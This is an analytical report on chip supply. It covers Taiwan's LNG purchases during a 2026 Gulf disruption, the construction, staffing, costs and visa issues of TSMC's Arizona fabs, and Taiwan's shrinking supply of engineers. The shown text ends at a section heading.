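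Those statements came early, and both organisations had reasons to sound calm. TSMC's later revenue is better evidence. A wafer spends three months in the fab, so a serious loss of production in the spring would have reduced sales in the summer. Instead, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was 72% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. Higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products could have offset a small loss of production, but not a long stoppage.

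The predictions of trouble within weeks probably relied too much on the size of the LNG reserve. It held only twelve days of gas, but two-thirds of Taiwan's suppliers were still delivering, and CPC could outbid poorer buyers for the remaining gas it needed. A helium forecast based only on Qatar's share of imports would not have accounted for how much TSMC recycles.

Smaller chipmakers may still have lost some output. Some in the industry expected shortages of less profitable chips if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, and it has now lasted that long. But Qatar's exports have partly recovered, so the pressure on helium supplies has probably eased.

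### Who went without the gas

LNG plants can't quickly produce much more than usual, so most of the gas that Taiwan bought in the spring would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Japan and South Korea gave up some cargoes, and both turned to coal to limit the effect of high gas prices. They could do this more easily than most countries.

Pakistan was in a weaker position. In late June it was trying to buy LNG for delivery within days, as gCaptain reported in *Pakistan Urgently Seeks LNG as Hormuz Flare-Up Chokes Supply* (2026). Taiwan and Pakistan were buying in the same market, and each purchase by a rich country raised the price for everyone else, though there is no evidence that Taiwan took a cargo meant for Pakistan.

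Competition for LNG cargoes continued into the winter. In October Europe had little gas in storage and was competing with Asia for supplies, according to The National's *World’s top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter* (2026). In late November South Korea's industry minister asked Qatar to give his country priority once supplies return to normal, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea asks Qatar to prioritize LNG supplies once production, shipping normalize* (2026). South Korea might be less willing to give up cargoes in another crisis.

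### Whether it would work again

Taiwan's economics ministry has presented the outcome as proof of resilience. It said repeatedly that there would be no gas shortage. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) says that in July the ministry still reported stable supplies and had already begun preparing for winter. The ministry has a good case, because the disruption lasted through the summer, when Taiwan uses the most electricity, and CPC kept finding gas to buy long after the first emergency purchases.

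Simorre and CSIS are more worried. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, has also treated the crisis as a warning. Money and friendly suppliers were enough to replace a third of Taiwan's gas, but they might not be enough to replace much more. If Taiwan lost Australia's gas as well as Qatar's and found no replacements, its 12 days of storage would run out in only about 18 days. CSIS notes that Australia already faces a production shortfall.

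The cost could also slow Taiwan's expansion. Simorre argues that losses at CPC and Taipower leave them less able to invest in gas storage, transmission lines and renewable energy. New fabs will need much of that investment by the end of the decade.

To depend less on the Gulf, Taiwan aims to raise the United States' share of its LNG from about 10% in 2025 to 15–20% by 2029 according to Simorre, or 25% according to CSIS. In October the government confirmed that CPC would invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan LNG project and buy 6 million tonnes a year from it (Focus Taiwan, *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project*, 2026). A modern gas plant generates about 7 kWh from a kilogram of LNG, so that much LNG would provide about 42 billion kWh a year, nearly as much as Taiwan got from Qatari gas in 2025.

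Alaskan gas would not pass through Hormuz, but it would not help during a blockade of Taiwan. It will reach Taiwan in 2032 at the earliest, according to Focus Taiwan's *台湾中油、アラスカLNG600万トンを毎年調達へ 経済部が発表 最大44億米ドルを投資* (2026). Until then, Taiwan will probably have to replace any lost Qatari gas much as it did in 2026, by buying cargoes that other countries also want.

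## TSMC's plant in Arizona

A fab outside Taiwan doesn't depend on the island's reservoirs, power grid or fuel imports. But it needs people who can build and run it, and few places have many of them. TSMC announced a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and in 2023 blamed a delay on a lack of skilled workers. The fab has made chips in volume since late 2024, with yields similar to Taiwan's, but TSMC needed hundreds of its Taiwanese employees to reach that point.

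### From one fab to twelve facilities

TSMC first planned to spend $12 billion on a fab that would make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm process (N5), starting in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to Zafar's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US*. In December 2022, as the first machines arrived, TSMC (2022) still expected production in 2024, but on N4, an improved version of N5. It had also started building a second fab, for N3, due to open in 2026.

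In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, postponed the first fab to 2025. He said the company could not find enough people with experience installing machines in a chip factory. Six months later he postponed the second fab to 2027 or 2028, citing customer demand and the size of US government incentives.

The first fab then made up the lost time. Wei told investors that the fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to a transcript on SemiWiki. The online encyclopedia entry *TSMC Arizona* dates the start to early 2025, at 10,000 wafers a month, with a plan to reach 30,000. The second fab is still about a year behind the 2022 plan, although TSMC brought its opening forward twice in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that American customers had pressed for an earlier date.

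The second delay probably reduced the world's supply of AI chips more than the first. Packaging and HBM limited the supply of accelerators in 2025, so extra N4 wafers would have helped little. But N3 wafers were scarce in 2026, and the second fab would have raised TSMC's N3 output by about 6% if it had opened on time and started at 10,000 wafers a month. Liu did not blame the second delay on labour.

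TSMC has raised its planned investment to $265 billion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the total was $365 billion. TSMC corrected him, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The $100 billion that Wei had mentioned on stage was the sum he had already announced in July. A tax deadline may explain the timing of the ceremony. According to SemiWiki, chip factories qualify for a federal tax credit only if construction begins before the end of 2026.

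Only the first fab is producing chips. TSMC will start moving machines into the third fab in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026) reports that early work on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant had begun by April 2026. The fifth fab has no public opening date, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026).

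| Phase | Node | State in December 2026 | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
| Fab 2 | N3 | Building complete, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| Fab 3 | N2 and A16, a later node | Under construction | By the end of the decade | GeekRadar |
| Fab 4 | N2 and A16 | Early construction | No date | Phoenix Business Journal; TSMC |
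| Fab 5 | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December | No date | GeekRadar |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | No date | Phoenix Business Journal |

The full plan consists of six fabs, two packaging plants and at least four more buildings that TSMC added in July. Local officials described the added buildings as fabs, but Wei told analysts that they include packaging plants.

### Who builds a fab and who runs it

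A fab needs construction workers first. Ironworkers and electricians put up the building, and pipefitters weld the lines that carry ultrapure water and gases. A rough weld can shed particles into those lines for years. More than 10,000 people had worked on the site by the end of 2022, and about 30,000 by December 2026, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026). Phoenix has plenty of construction workers, but Intel was building two fabs in nearby Chandler at the same time.

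Equipment installers start work once the cleanroom is ready. They set each machine on a floor that damps vibration, connect it to dozens of supply and exhaust lines, align it and test it for leaks. Many work for the machine makers and travel from one new fab to the next. Liu's complaint in 2023 was about these installers. The United States had built few leading-edge fabs in the previous decade, so few Americans had done this work often.

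After that, technicians keep the machines running by replacing worn parts, cleaning chambers and responding to alarms. TSMC doesn't require a college degree for these jobs and trains people for free. A new technician can be useful within months.

Process engineers, who decide how each machine should treat the wafer and find out why chips fail, take the longest to train. The Greater Phoenix Economic Council, a development agency, counts more than 140,000 local jobs in occupations relevant to chipmaking, far more than the 6,000 people TSMC needs for its first three fabs. But hardly any of the people in those jobs had run a TSMC process before the company arrived.

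### What process engineers know

A machine's settings, such as gas flow, pressure, power and time, are called a recipe. TSMC can send a recipe from Tainan to Phoenix in seconds, but the same recipe may cut a little too deep on one etching machine and too shallow on another. This is because two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and each one changes as deposits build up on its walls.

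If chips start failing in a ring near the edge of the wafer, the cause could be a worn part in an etcher, uneven polishing three steps earlier, or a nozzle that sprays too much photoresist. An engineer who has seen several such rings knows which machine to check first and whom to call, while a newcomer with the same manual may test every possibility as the fab loses wafers.

Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words. Harry Collins gave a classic example in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. No one succeeded using only written instructions, without contact with people who had already made one work. Chipmakers try to get around this problem by copying existing fabs as closely as they can. Intel's "Copy Exactly" method requires a new fab to match the original down to small details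 of its equipment and piping.

### What economists have measured

Economists usually describe learning by how much the cost of a unit falls as a company makes more of them:

cost of a unit = *c* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *c* is the cost of the first unit, *Q* is the total number made so far, and *b* sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by the same percentage. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers seven generations of DRAM made from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling, which corresponds to *b* = 0.32.

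They also found that a company learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another company made. Rivals abroad learned as much from a company's production as rivals at home did. Experience with one generation of memory chips usually helped little with the next.

A later study, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), gives preliminary estimates that learning is real but smaller than most people believe, with large spillovers between countries. It suggests that knowledge crosses borders because companies move it deliberately, for example by investing abroad or working with foreign customers.

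How well knowledge transfers between two fabs of the same company matters more for Arizona. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some of what engineers learned while developing a process applied only to the fab where they developed it, and was lost when the company moved production elsewhere. They also found that yields rose because engineers worked on problems, not just because the fab processed more wafers. Yields would therefore rise less with each wafer at a fab with few experienced engineers.

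Learning is especially valuable for AI chips because they are so large. Suppose a new fab starts with 0.4 defects per square centimetre and cuts this by 20% each time it doubles the number of wafers it has processed. After about six doublings it reaches 0.1. The simple yield formula then gives these results:

- a phone chip of 1 square centimetre goes from 67% to 90%
- an AI die of 8 square centimetres goes from 4% to 45%

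If the fab had those 0.4 defects after its first 1,000 wafers, it would need about 74,000 wafers to get to 0.1, or about seven months of production at 10,000 wafers a month. TSMC avoided most of this in Phoenix by starting with N4, which it had already produced in Taiwan for about two years, and by sending people who knew the process.

### The dispute over the delay

When Liu announced the delay in 2023, he said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers for a short time. TSMC reportedly sought about 500 visas, which the Arizona Pipe Trades union asked members of Congress to block. Aaron Butler, who led the state's council of building unions, accused TSMC of using a made-up skills shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour. The unions blamed the delay on poor management and said the site was unsafe.

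TSMC and the council settled in December 2023. They agreed to work together on training and safety and to meet regularly, and TSMC kept the right to bring in foreign specialists. The terms suggest that both sides were partly right. TSMC probably would not have needed new commitments on safety and communication if a lack of skill had been the only problem, and the unions accepted that some work required people from abroad.

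TSMC also relied on Taiwanese staff to run the fab. In August 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan, *The New York Times* reported. TSMC had sent many of its American recruits to train in Tainan for a year or more. Zhou (2024), in *TSMC's debacle in the American desert*, interviewed current and former employees about how the two groups worked together. Americans described long hours, rigid managers and meetings they couldn't follow. Some Taiwanese engineers thought their American colleagues were too reluctant to work overtime or obey instructions.

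Deborah Howington, who recruited staff for TSMC in the United States, sued the company that same month. She alleged that it favoured Taiwanese and Chinese candidates, including by asking for Mandarin in jobs that didn't need it. More than a dozen current and former employees had joined the case by November 2024. TSMC has said it hires and promotes without regard to nationality. Speaking Mandarin is the quickest way for engineers from Tainan to solve a problem together, but it excludes the local engineers who most need to learn from them.

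### Yield, cost and build time

The Arizona plant's yields turned out well. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said that early production in Phoenix had yields about four percentage points higher than comparable fabs in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* calls the fab's yields comparable to Taiwan's. TSMC and the city both have an interest in reporting good yields, but customers' orders support their claims. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reported on Apple's use of the plant. Nvidia celebrated its first Blackwell wafer there in October 2025, and AMD (2026) has validated server processors made in Phoenix.

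Apple's orders probably use a large part of the fab. If each chip measures 1 square centimetre, a wafer yields nearly 600 of them, so 100 million chips a year take about 14,500 wafers a month, almost half of the planned 30,000. Some of Apple's chips are smaller, which would leave more wafers for AI.

TSMC began building its Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. TechPowerUp overstates this as nearly five years, and gives two years as typical in Taiwan. The plant was slow to build even by American standards. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that American fabs built from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production, compared with 654 days in Taiwan. The pandemic and the complexity of an EUV fab account for some of the extra time in Arizona.

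Much of the delay at TSMC's first Arizona fab came after the first machines arrived. Volume production began nearly two years later, and TSMC plans to cut that interval to about a year at the second fab. Success would be good evidence that inexperienced installers were a problem in 2023 and that TSMC has largely solved it.

The cost gap between Arizona and Taiwan is much wider for constructing a fab's buildings than for processing wafers. In January 2023 Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said the building and its facilities could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan, partly because of labour, permits and safety rules. But machines cost about the same everywhere and account for most of a fab's price. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10% more than in Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that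 her company paid 5% to 20% more for chips from Arizona.

Even a 20% premium on logic would raise the component cost of an accelerator by less than 3%. TSMC passes on some of the premium, since its prices vary by place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. In July 2026, TSMC expected new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 points later. It can afford this because its gross margin was 67.7% when it made the forecast.

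### Was there a national shortage?

In July 2023, the month of Liu's announcement, SIA's *Chipping Away* (2023) forecast that American chip companies would have 67,000 unfilled jobs by 2030. Oxford Economics, which did the analysis, expected the industry's workforce to grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 as companies built the fabs they had announced. It estimated that companies would fill only 48,000 of the 115,000 new jobs if students kept completing degrees at current rates. The missing workers would include 26,400 technicians, 27,300 engineers and 13,400 computer scientists.

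SIA's estimate leaves out how workers and employers respond to a shortage, so it is not really a forecast of what will happen. If chipmakers raise pay, people move from other industries and more students choose the field. By the same method, SIA expected 1.4 million of 3.85 million new technical jobs across the US economy to go unfilled. To fill their gap, chipmakers would need to attract workers equal to less than 2% of those 3.85 million jobs. SIA also had a reason to prefer a large estimate, because it was asking Congress for more training money and easier immigration.

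Critics of such forecasts point to pay and working conditions. Teitelbaum's *Falling Behind?* (2014) describes several alarms since the Second World War about a shortage of American scientists and engineers, most of which ended in a surplus. A McKinsey survey found that in 2023, 53% of American chip and electronics workers were likely to leave their jobs within months, up from 40% in 2021. They most often cited a lack of career development and flexibility. Twelve-hour shifts and calls at night make it harder for chipmakers to compete with software companies for workers.

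Later events have counted against the forecast. Intel announced 15,000 job cuts in 2024 and made further deep cuts in 2025, including nearly 700 in Chandler, a short drive from TSMC's site. It also delayed its Ohio fabs to 2030 or later. The layoffs would have helped TSMC if the shortage were of chip workers in general, but engineers from Intel still have to learn how TSMC does things.

TSMC has recruited steadily in Arizona, where its staff grew from 2,200 in August 2024 to more than 3,500 by July 2026, or roughly 650 a year. It wants 6,000 by the end of the decade, according to In Business Phoenix's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*, and that pace is almost enough to get there. In December 2026 Wei forecast that the whole expansion would create 18,000 TSMC jobs. Filling them within ten years would take 1,800 hires a year, nearly three times the recent rate, plus replacements for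 people who leave.

### Visas and the raid in Georgia

A company that needs experienced people quickly can bring them to the US on several kinds of visa. The L-1 lets it transfer managers and employees with specialised knowledge from a foreign office. The E-2 covers essential staff of investors from certain countries, including Taiwan. The H-1B is for skilled workers in general, but most employers must enter a lottery for 85,000 places a year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on most new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, initially for one year.

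The $100,000 H-1B visa fee alone would not stop TSMC. Paying it for a thousand workers would cost $100 million, or 0.04% of the company's planned investment, and TSMC can use L-1 visas to transfer its own staff. The fee would be a greater burden on smaller suppliers.

Equipment installers often need to stay only a few weeks or months. Many use the B-1 business visa, which allows foreigners to install machines bought from abroad, or to train Americans to do so, but not to do ordinary construction work. On a busy site, installation can be hard to distinguish from construction.

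On 4 September 2025, immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Ellabell, Georgia, and detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Many were there to install equipment, on business visas or a visa waiver. South Korea flew its citizens home a week later, and Hyundai's chief executive said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months. The two governments then agreed that Korean companies could use business visas and the waiver to install, service and repair equipment for their American investments.

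A similar raid in Phoenix in late 2026 would interrupt the fitting out of the second fab. At 10,000 wafers a month, a three-month delay would reduce output by 30,000 N3 wafers, almost 7% of what smartphone makers ordered for 2026. There is no sign that the government plans such a raid. Trump said after the Georgia raid that he wanted foreign experts to come and train Americans, and TSMC's expansion is one of his favourite projects.

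### Water and power in the desert

Phoenix is far drier than Hsinchu or Tainan. The first fab needs about 4.7 million gallons (18,000 tonnes) of water a day. TSMC expected to recycle about 65% of this at first. It is building a reclamation plant, due in 2028, that should raise the rate to 90% or more. In Business Phoenix describes the plant's design as "near zero liquid discharge", meaning almost no wastewater leaves the site.

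A fab that recycles 65% of its water takes 35 litres from the city for every 100 it uses. At 90% it takes 10, so three fabs at 90% would need less city water than one at 65%, but ten would still need almost three times as much.

Phoenix gets about 40% of its water from the Colorado River. The current rules for sharing the river during shortages expire at the end of 2026, and the canal that brings the water to Phoenix is among the first to lose supply when the river is low. But Phoenix also draws on two other rivers and stores water underground. Farms use most of Arizona's water, as they do in Taiwan, and cities can buy or lease some of it.

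Electricity looks like less of a constraint in Arizona than in Taiwan. At TSMC's average of about 2,800 kWh per wafer, a fab making 30,000 wafers a month would need about 115 MW continuously. Ten such fabs would need about 1.2 GW, or more with newer nodes. The local utility, Arizona Public Service, has a summer peak of over 8 GW and also has to serve many new data centres. However, the state can draw on the large Palo Verde nuclear plant, pipeline gas and power lines to its neighbours, so a closure of the Strait of Hormuz would not cut off its fuel.

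The fab is still vulnerable to brief failures. In September 2025 a power fault stopped a nearby plant where Linde makes industrial gases for TSMC. Culpium reported that the fab shut down for at least several hours and scrapped thousands of wafers. At 10,000–30,000 wafers a month, that would be several days' production or more. Taiwan's larger blackouts in 2021 and 2022 did TSMC less visible harm. Taiwan's chip clusters have more suppliers close by, which probably makes it easier to replace one that fails.

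### How much capacity leaves Taiwan, and when

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement in January 2026. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and another $250 billion would help bring over the rest of the chip supply chain, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and offered relief from chip tariffs. While a company is building American fabs, it can import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity without paying the chip tariffs.

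US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, called that impossible. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin expected Taiwan to have 85% of the capacity at 5 nm and below in 2030 and the United States 15%, with Taiwan's share falling to 80% in 2036.

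| Forecast | US share | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chip supply chain | 40% | January 2029 | Lutnick |
| Capacity at 5 nm and below | 15% | 2030 | Kung |
| Capacity at 5 nm and below | 20% | 2036 | Kung |
| World capacity below 10 nm | 28% | 2032 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below | about 30% | When the announced fabs are complete | City of Phoenix |

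Kung's figure for 2030 fits the construction schedule best. By then TSMC will probably have three fabs running in Arizona. At 30,000 wafers a month each, they would make 15% of the combined total if Taiwan made 510,000 a month. That output for Taiwan is about three times TSMC's N3 output in mid-2026, which seems reasonable because it also includes N5 and N2. Varadarajan and colleagues also counted Intel and Samsung, and wrote before Intel delayed its Ohio fabs.

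Lutnick's target is out of reach. The third fab will not receive its first machines until September 2027, and work on the fourth and fifth has barely started. In July 2026 Wei said that the schedule for the latest $100 billion of investment would depend on the market. TSMC is also looking at sites in Texas, according to 张, but a fab started there in 2027 would not reach full output before 2030.

TSMC is building new advanced fabs in Taiwan too, not closing existing ones to fill Arizona, so "leaves Taiwan" is also a little misleading. Taiwan's capacity will grow even as its share falls. Newer nodes will continue to start there. N3 will reach Phoenix almost five years after it entered production in Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials have said that overseas fabs should stay two generations behind.

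AI accelerators also need packaging, and TSMC has to send Blackwell wafers from Phoenix to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. It has given no opening date for its first Arizona packaging plant. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production nearby in early 2028. Until one of the two companies can package accelerators in volume in Arizona, making more wafers in Phoenix will do little to reduce the AI industry's dependence on Taiwan.

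## Taiwan's shrinking supply of engineers

Nearly nine in ten TSMC employees work in Taiwan, where births have almost halved since 2016. That decline can't have affected the supply of engineers yet, because children born in 2016 won't reach university age until 2034. So far TSMC has hired as many people as it planned, while other employers in Taiwan have had more trouble hiring. During the 2030s, TSMC's growth will probably strain the supply of engineers more than the falling birth rate will.

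### Births and graduates

Taiwan had 208,440 births in 2016 and 107,812 in 2025, according to interior ministry data in the Taipei Times. Focus Taiwan reported that the 2025 figure was about 18,000 below the government's worst-case projection. Births then fell another 15.9% in the first five months of 2026, according to TVBS (2026).

An engineer with a master's degree usually starts work at about 24, so these births will affect hiring in the 2040s. An earlier fall in births, from about 305,000 in 2000 to about 167,000 in 2010, will cut the number of people turning 24 by roughly 45% between 2024 and 2034. Births rose again in the mid-2010s, so that number will then recover for a few years before falling by almost half between 2040 and 2049.

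The number of graduates will probably fall less than the number of young people. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Taiwan* (2026) cites projections for 2039 by Taiwan's education ministry. Universities would award 21.3% fewer bachelor's degrees than in 2023, but only 5.7% fewer master's degrees. Half of TSMC's staff have a master's degree.

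Master's courses can stay nearly full even as the age group shrinks, because they turn away so many applicants. National Cheng Kung University in Tainan told JST that it has about ten applicants for each place, though many of them presumably also apply elsewhere. To fill the same places, universities may have to accept weaker students. The projection also ends a year before people born in 2016 turn 24.

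Taiwan's economics ministry estimated that the country would need 1.36 million more people with science and engineering training from 2021 to 2030 and would get only 670,000. The supply figure, about 67,000 a year, is useful, but the gap of 690,000 is hard to believe. If the gap grew evenly, it would have reached about 380,000 by mid-2026, but the recruitment site 1111 Job Bank had only about 161,000 openings a month across the technology industry in 2026, according to SETN's *科技業職缺年增12.6%！半導體製造工作機會數3年成長近5成*. Some of the missing workers would be in other industries, but probably not most.

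### Job openings

104 Job Bank, Taiwan's largest recruitment site, counted 47,000 openings a month in the chip industry in 2026, over 20% more than a year earlier (Focus Taiwan, *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search*, 2026). Earlier counts come from JST, Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor-related job openings in Taiwan at 23,000 per month* (2023) and the Indian newspaper The Tribune (2025).

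| Period | Chip industry openings per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 38,000 | JST |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 23,000 | Focus Taiwan |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 26,000 | JST |
| May 2025 | 34,000 | The Tribune |
| 2026, as of September | 47,000 | Focus Taiwan |

Jeff Lin, a vice president of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, blamed the shortage on ageing and falling births, according to FTV News' *34,000 job openings available in Taiwan’s semiconductor industry*. But openings fell by 40% in one year and then doubled in three years. The population changes too slowly to explain these swings, and changes in demand for chips explain them better.

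Openings also overstate the shortage, since they include jobs that companies fill within days. A better measure is the vacancy rate, the share of all positions that are empty. JST reports that in August 2024 it was 2.9% for makers of electronic components, which include chipmakers, and 2.84% for Taiwan as a whole. These figures predate the 2026 hiring surge, but they suggest that chipmakers were about as short of staff as the average employer.

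The electricity and energy industry had a vacancy rate of 4.72%, among the highest in Taiwan. Fabs need the power stations and substations that these workers build and run, so a shortage of engineers at Taipower could limit chipmaking even if TSMC were fully staffed.

### TSMC can pay more

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, 8% more than a year earlier. It hired over 9,200 people that year, exceeding the target of 8,000 reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC launches large recruitment campaign to hire 8,000 in 2025* (2025). It planned to hire another 8,000 in 2026 and to pay new engineers with a master's degree about NT$2.2 million (US$69,000) a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026* (2026).

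Average pay and benefits at TSMC rose by 21% in 2025, to NT$4.33 million per employee. Pay and benefits for all staff came to about 10% of revenue, so raising everyone's pay by a tenth would cost about 1% of revenue. TSMC spends much more on staff than on electricity or water, but it can still afford to outbid almost any other employer in Taiwan.

### Where the shortage shows up

Smaller chip companies can't match this. In 2023 average monthly pay was NT$61,266 at companies that process wafers and NT$51,349 at companies that package and test chips, according to JST. Companies also pay for university training programmes, but staff at National Cheng Kung University said that students who take part in one company's programme often go to work for a more popular company.

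Technicians are scarce too. Technology companies advertised 35% more jobs for technicians and production workers in 2026 than a year earlier, according to SETN's *免高學歷年薪破80萬！半導體大廠急搶「這類基層」 近5成企業願加薪*. One large chipmaker offered average pay of more than NT$800,000 a year and lowered its entry requirements. TSMC's production workers earned over NT$1 million on average in 2025.

The evidence on suppliers is weaker. SETN reported that over three years, openings in chip manufacturing rose by 45%, while other chip-related openings doubled. Suppliers may be losing people to chipmakers, or they may just have more orders. 104 Job Bank also found that demand was shifting towards support for fab construction, machine assembly and yield improvement, which a new fab needs first.

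A shortage of engineers at suppliers could hurt TSMC, because its machines would stand idle for longer if an equipment company had nobody to repair them. TSMC seems to recognise that it depends on its suppliers' skills. In 2025 it sent specialists to some of their factories to train managers and production workers in quality control.

The shortage is clearest outside the chip industry. Traditional manufacturers have struggled to hire and keep skilled workers, according to *Taiwan manufacturers put 78.9% of new investment into machines as hiring fails* (Shu, 2026). Car suppliers described the shortage as a structural risk. Taiwan's car industry already had a vacancy rate of 3.57% in 2024, well above the rate for electronic components.

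### Repairs in the middle of the night

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, once said that a machine that breaks down at one in the morning is repaired at two in Taiwan, but only the next day in the United States. Technicians in Taiwanese fabs typically work 12-hour shifts, so someone is always there to run the first checks. If these don't solve the problem, the technician phones an on-call engineer. The engineer may call the machine's maker, which keeps service staff and spare parts near the science park.

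Suppose a fab makes 30,000 wafers a month and one of the 20 machines at its slowest step breaks down. The fab loses about two wafers of output an hour. Repairing the machine seven hours sooner saves about 15 wafers, worth $300,000 at N3 prices. A quick repair also protects wafers that can't wait long between steps because their surfaces would oxidise.

This way of working depends on people accepting night calls, and few TSMC employees leave. Turnover was 2.9% in 2025, down from 3.5% in 2024. Among employees in their first year, it was 5.7%. In TSMC's survey, 84% of respondents considered their pay reasonable, compared with a benchmark of 60% for high-performing companies worldwide. Employees may be less frank with their employer than with an outsider, but the low turnover suggests most think the job is worth it.

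TSMC's staff may be less willing to stay if profits fall. Its bonuses and profit sharing in Taiwan came to NT$206 billion for 2025, about half of what it spent on pay and benefits worldwide. But it would also need fewer new engineers in a slump.

### Recruitment by Chinese firms

Chinese chipmakers have recruited in Taiwan for years, often offering two or three times an engineer's salary. In 2019 the Taiwanese magazine *Business Weekly* estimated that more than 3,000 chip engineers had left for China. TSMC hired about three times that many people in 2025, so the loss of staff was manageable. The knowledge the engineers took with them was a more serious loss. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, helped China's largest foundry, SMIC, develop its 14 nm and 7 nm processes.

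In 2021 Taiwan's labour ministry told recruitment companies to stop advertising jobs in China. A 2022 change to the National Security Act set prison terms of up to 12 years for passing key technologies to hostile foreign powers. Investigators raided offices they suspected Chinese companies were running under false names. In March 2025 they said they were looking into 11 companies, including SMIC.

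It is hard to tell how well this has worked. 104 Job Bank found few postings for jobs in China, Hong Kong and Macau in 2026, but a ban on advertising would reduce postings even if recruiters were still approaching engineers privately.

### Staff for TSMC's own fabs abroad

TSMC itself now sends more engineers out of Taiwan. It had about 10,000 employees abroad at the end of 2025, many of them hired locally. By August 2024, about 1,100 of its employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. If TSMC sent as many to each of the next five or six plants it plans abroad, it would have to send 5,500–6,600 people, or 7–8% of its staff in Taiwan.

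TSMC will probably need fewer people at any one time, since the plants will open in different years and staff can move from one to the next. Managers may be scarcer than engineers. In September, Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, said the company's overseas expansion faces a talent management gap (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). In the long run, fabs abroad should ease the strain on Taiwan, because local people will fill most of the jobs there.

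### Training, immigration and automation

A 2021 law lets Taiwan's national universities set up graduate schools with companies, and seven of the first 12 focus on chips. In 2023 the 12 schools received NT$1.1 billion from 140 companies and about NT$1 billion from a government fund, according to JST. The total was about 0.5% of what TSMC spent on staff in 2025. The schools add to the supply of engineers only if they attract students who would otherwise have studied something else or been turned away.

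High pay has also made it harder to train researchers. The number of doctoral students in science and engineering fell from about 15,000 in 2014 to 13,000 in 2023, partly because companies pay people with a master's degree so well.

*Taiwan aims to train 60,000 IC specialists by 2030* (Han, 2026) describes a much larger government target. The 60,000 is close to the size of Taiwan's chip design workforce, which the economics ministry expected to reach 67,000–72,000 in 2026. Short courses will probably have to supply many of the 60,000.

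Immigration has added few engineers so far. Taiwan's science parks had about 25,000 foreign workers in 2024, but only about 1,400 were specialists or technical staff. The rest were migrant workers in jobs such as production. President Lai has promised simpler work permits, and the new graduate schools must teach some courses in English, which should help foreign students. But even if the number of foreign specialists tripled, that would add only about 2,800 people, and TSMC would hire that many in less than four months at its 2025 pace.

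Automation has probably done more. Overhead carriers move wafers around a modern fab, and software sorts pictures of defects and raises an alarm when a machine drifts from its normal range. TSMC says such tools have helped its quality department cope with the company's expansion. In 2025 its technician workforce grew by only 2%, while its professional staff, most of whom are presumably engineers, grew by 10%. This suggests that automation is saving labour on the production line but that TSMC still needs many more engineers.

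AI tools could ease the shortage of engineers by taking over much of the work of finding out why chips fail. For now they also create jobs. Focus Taiwan reported that about a quarter of the industry's openings in 2026 involved AI. Replacing a worn part inside a vacuum chamber will probably be harder to automate than analysing data.

### The risk in the 2030s

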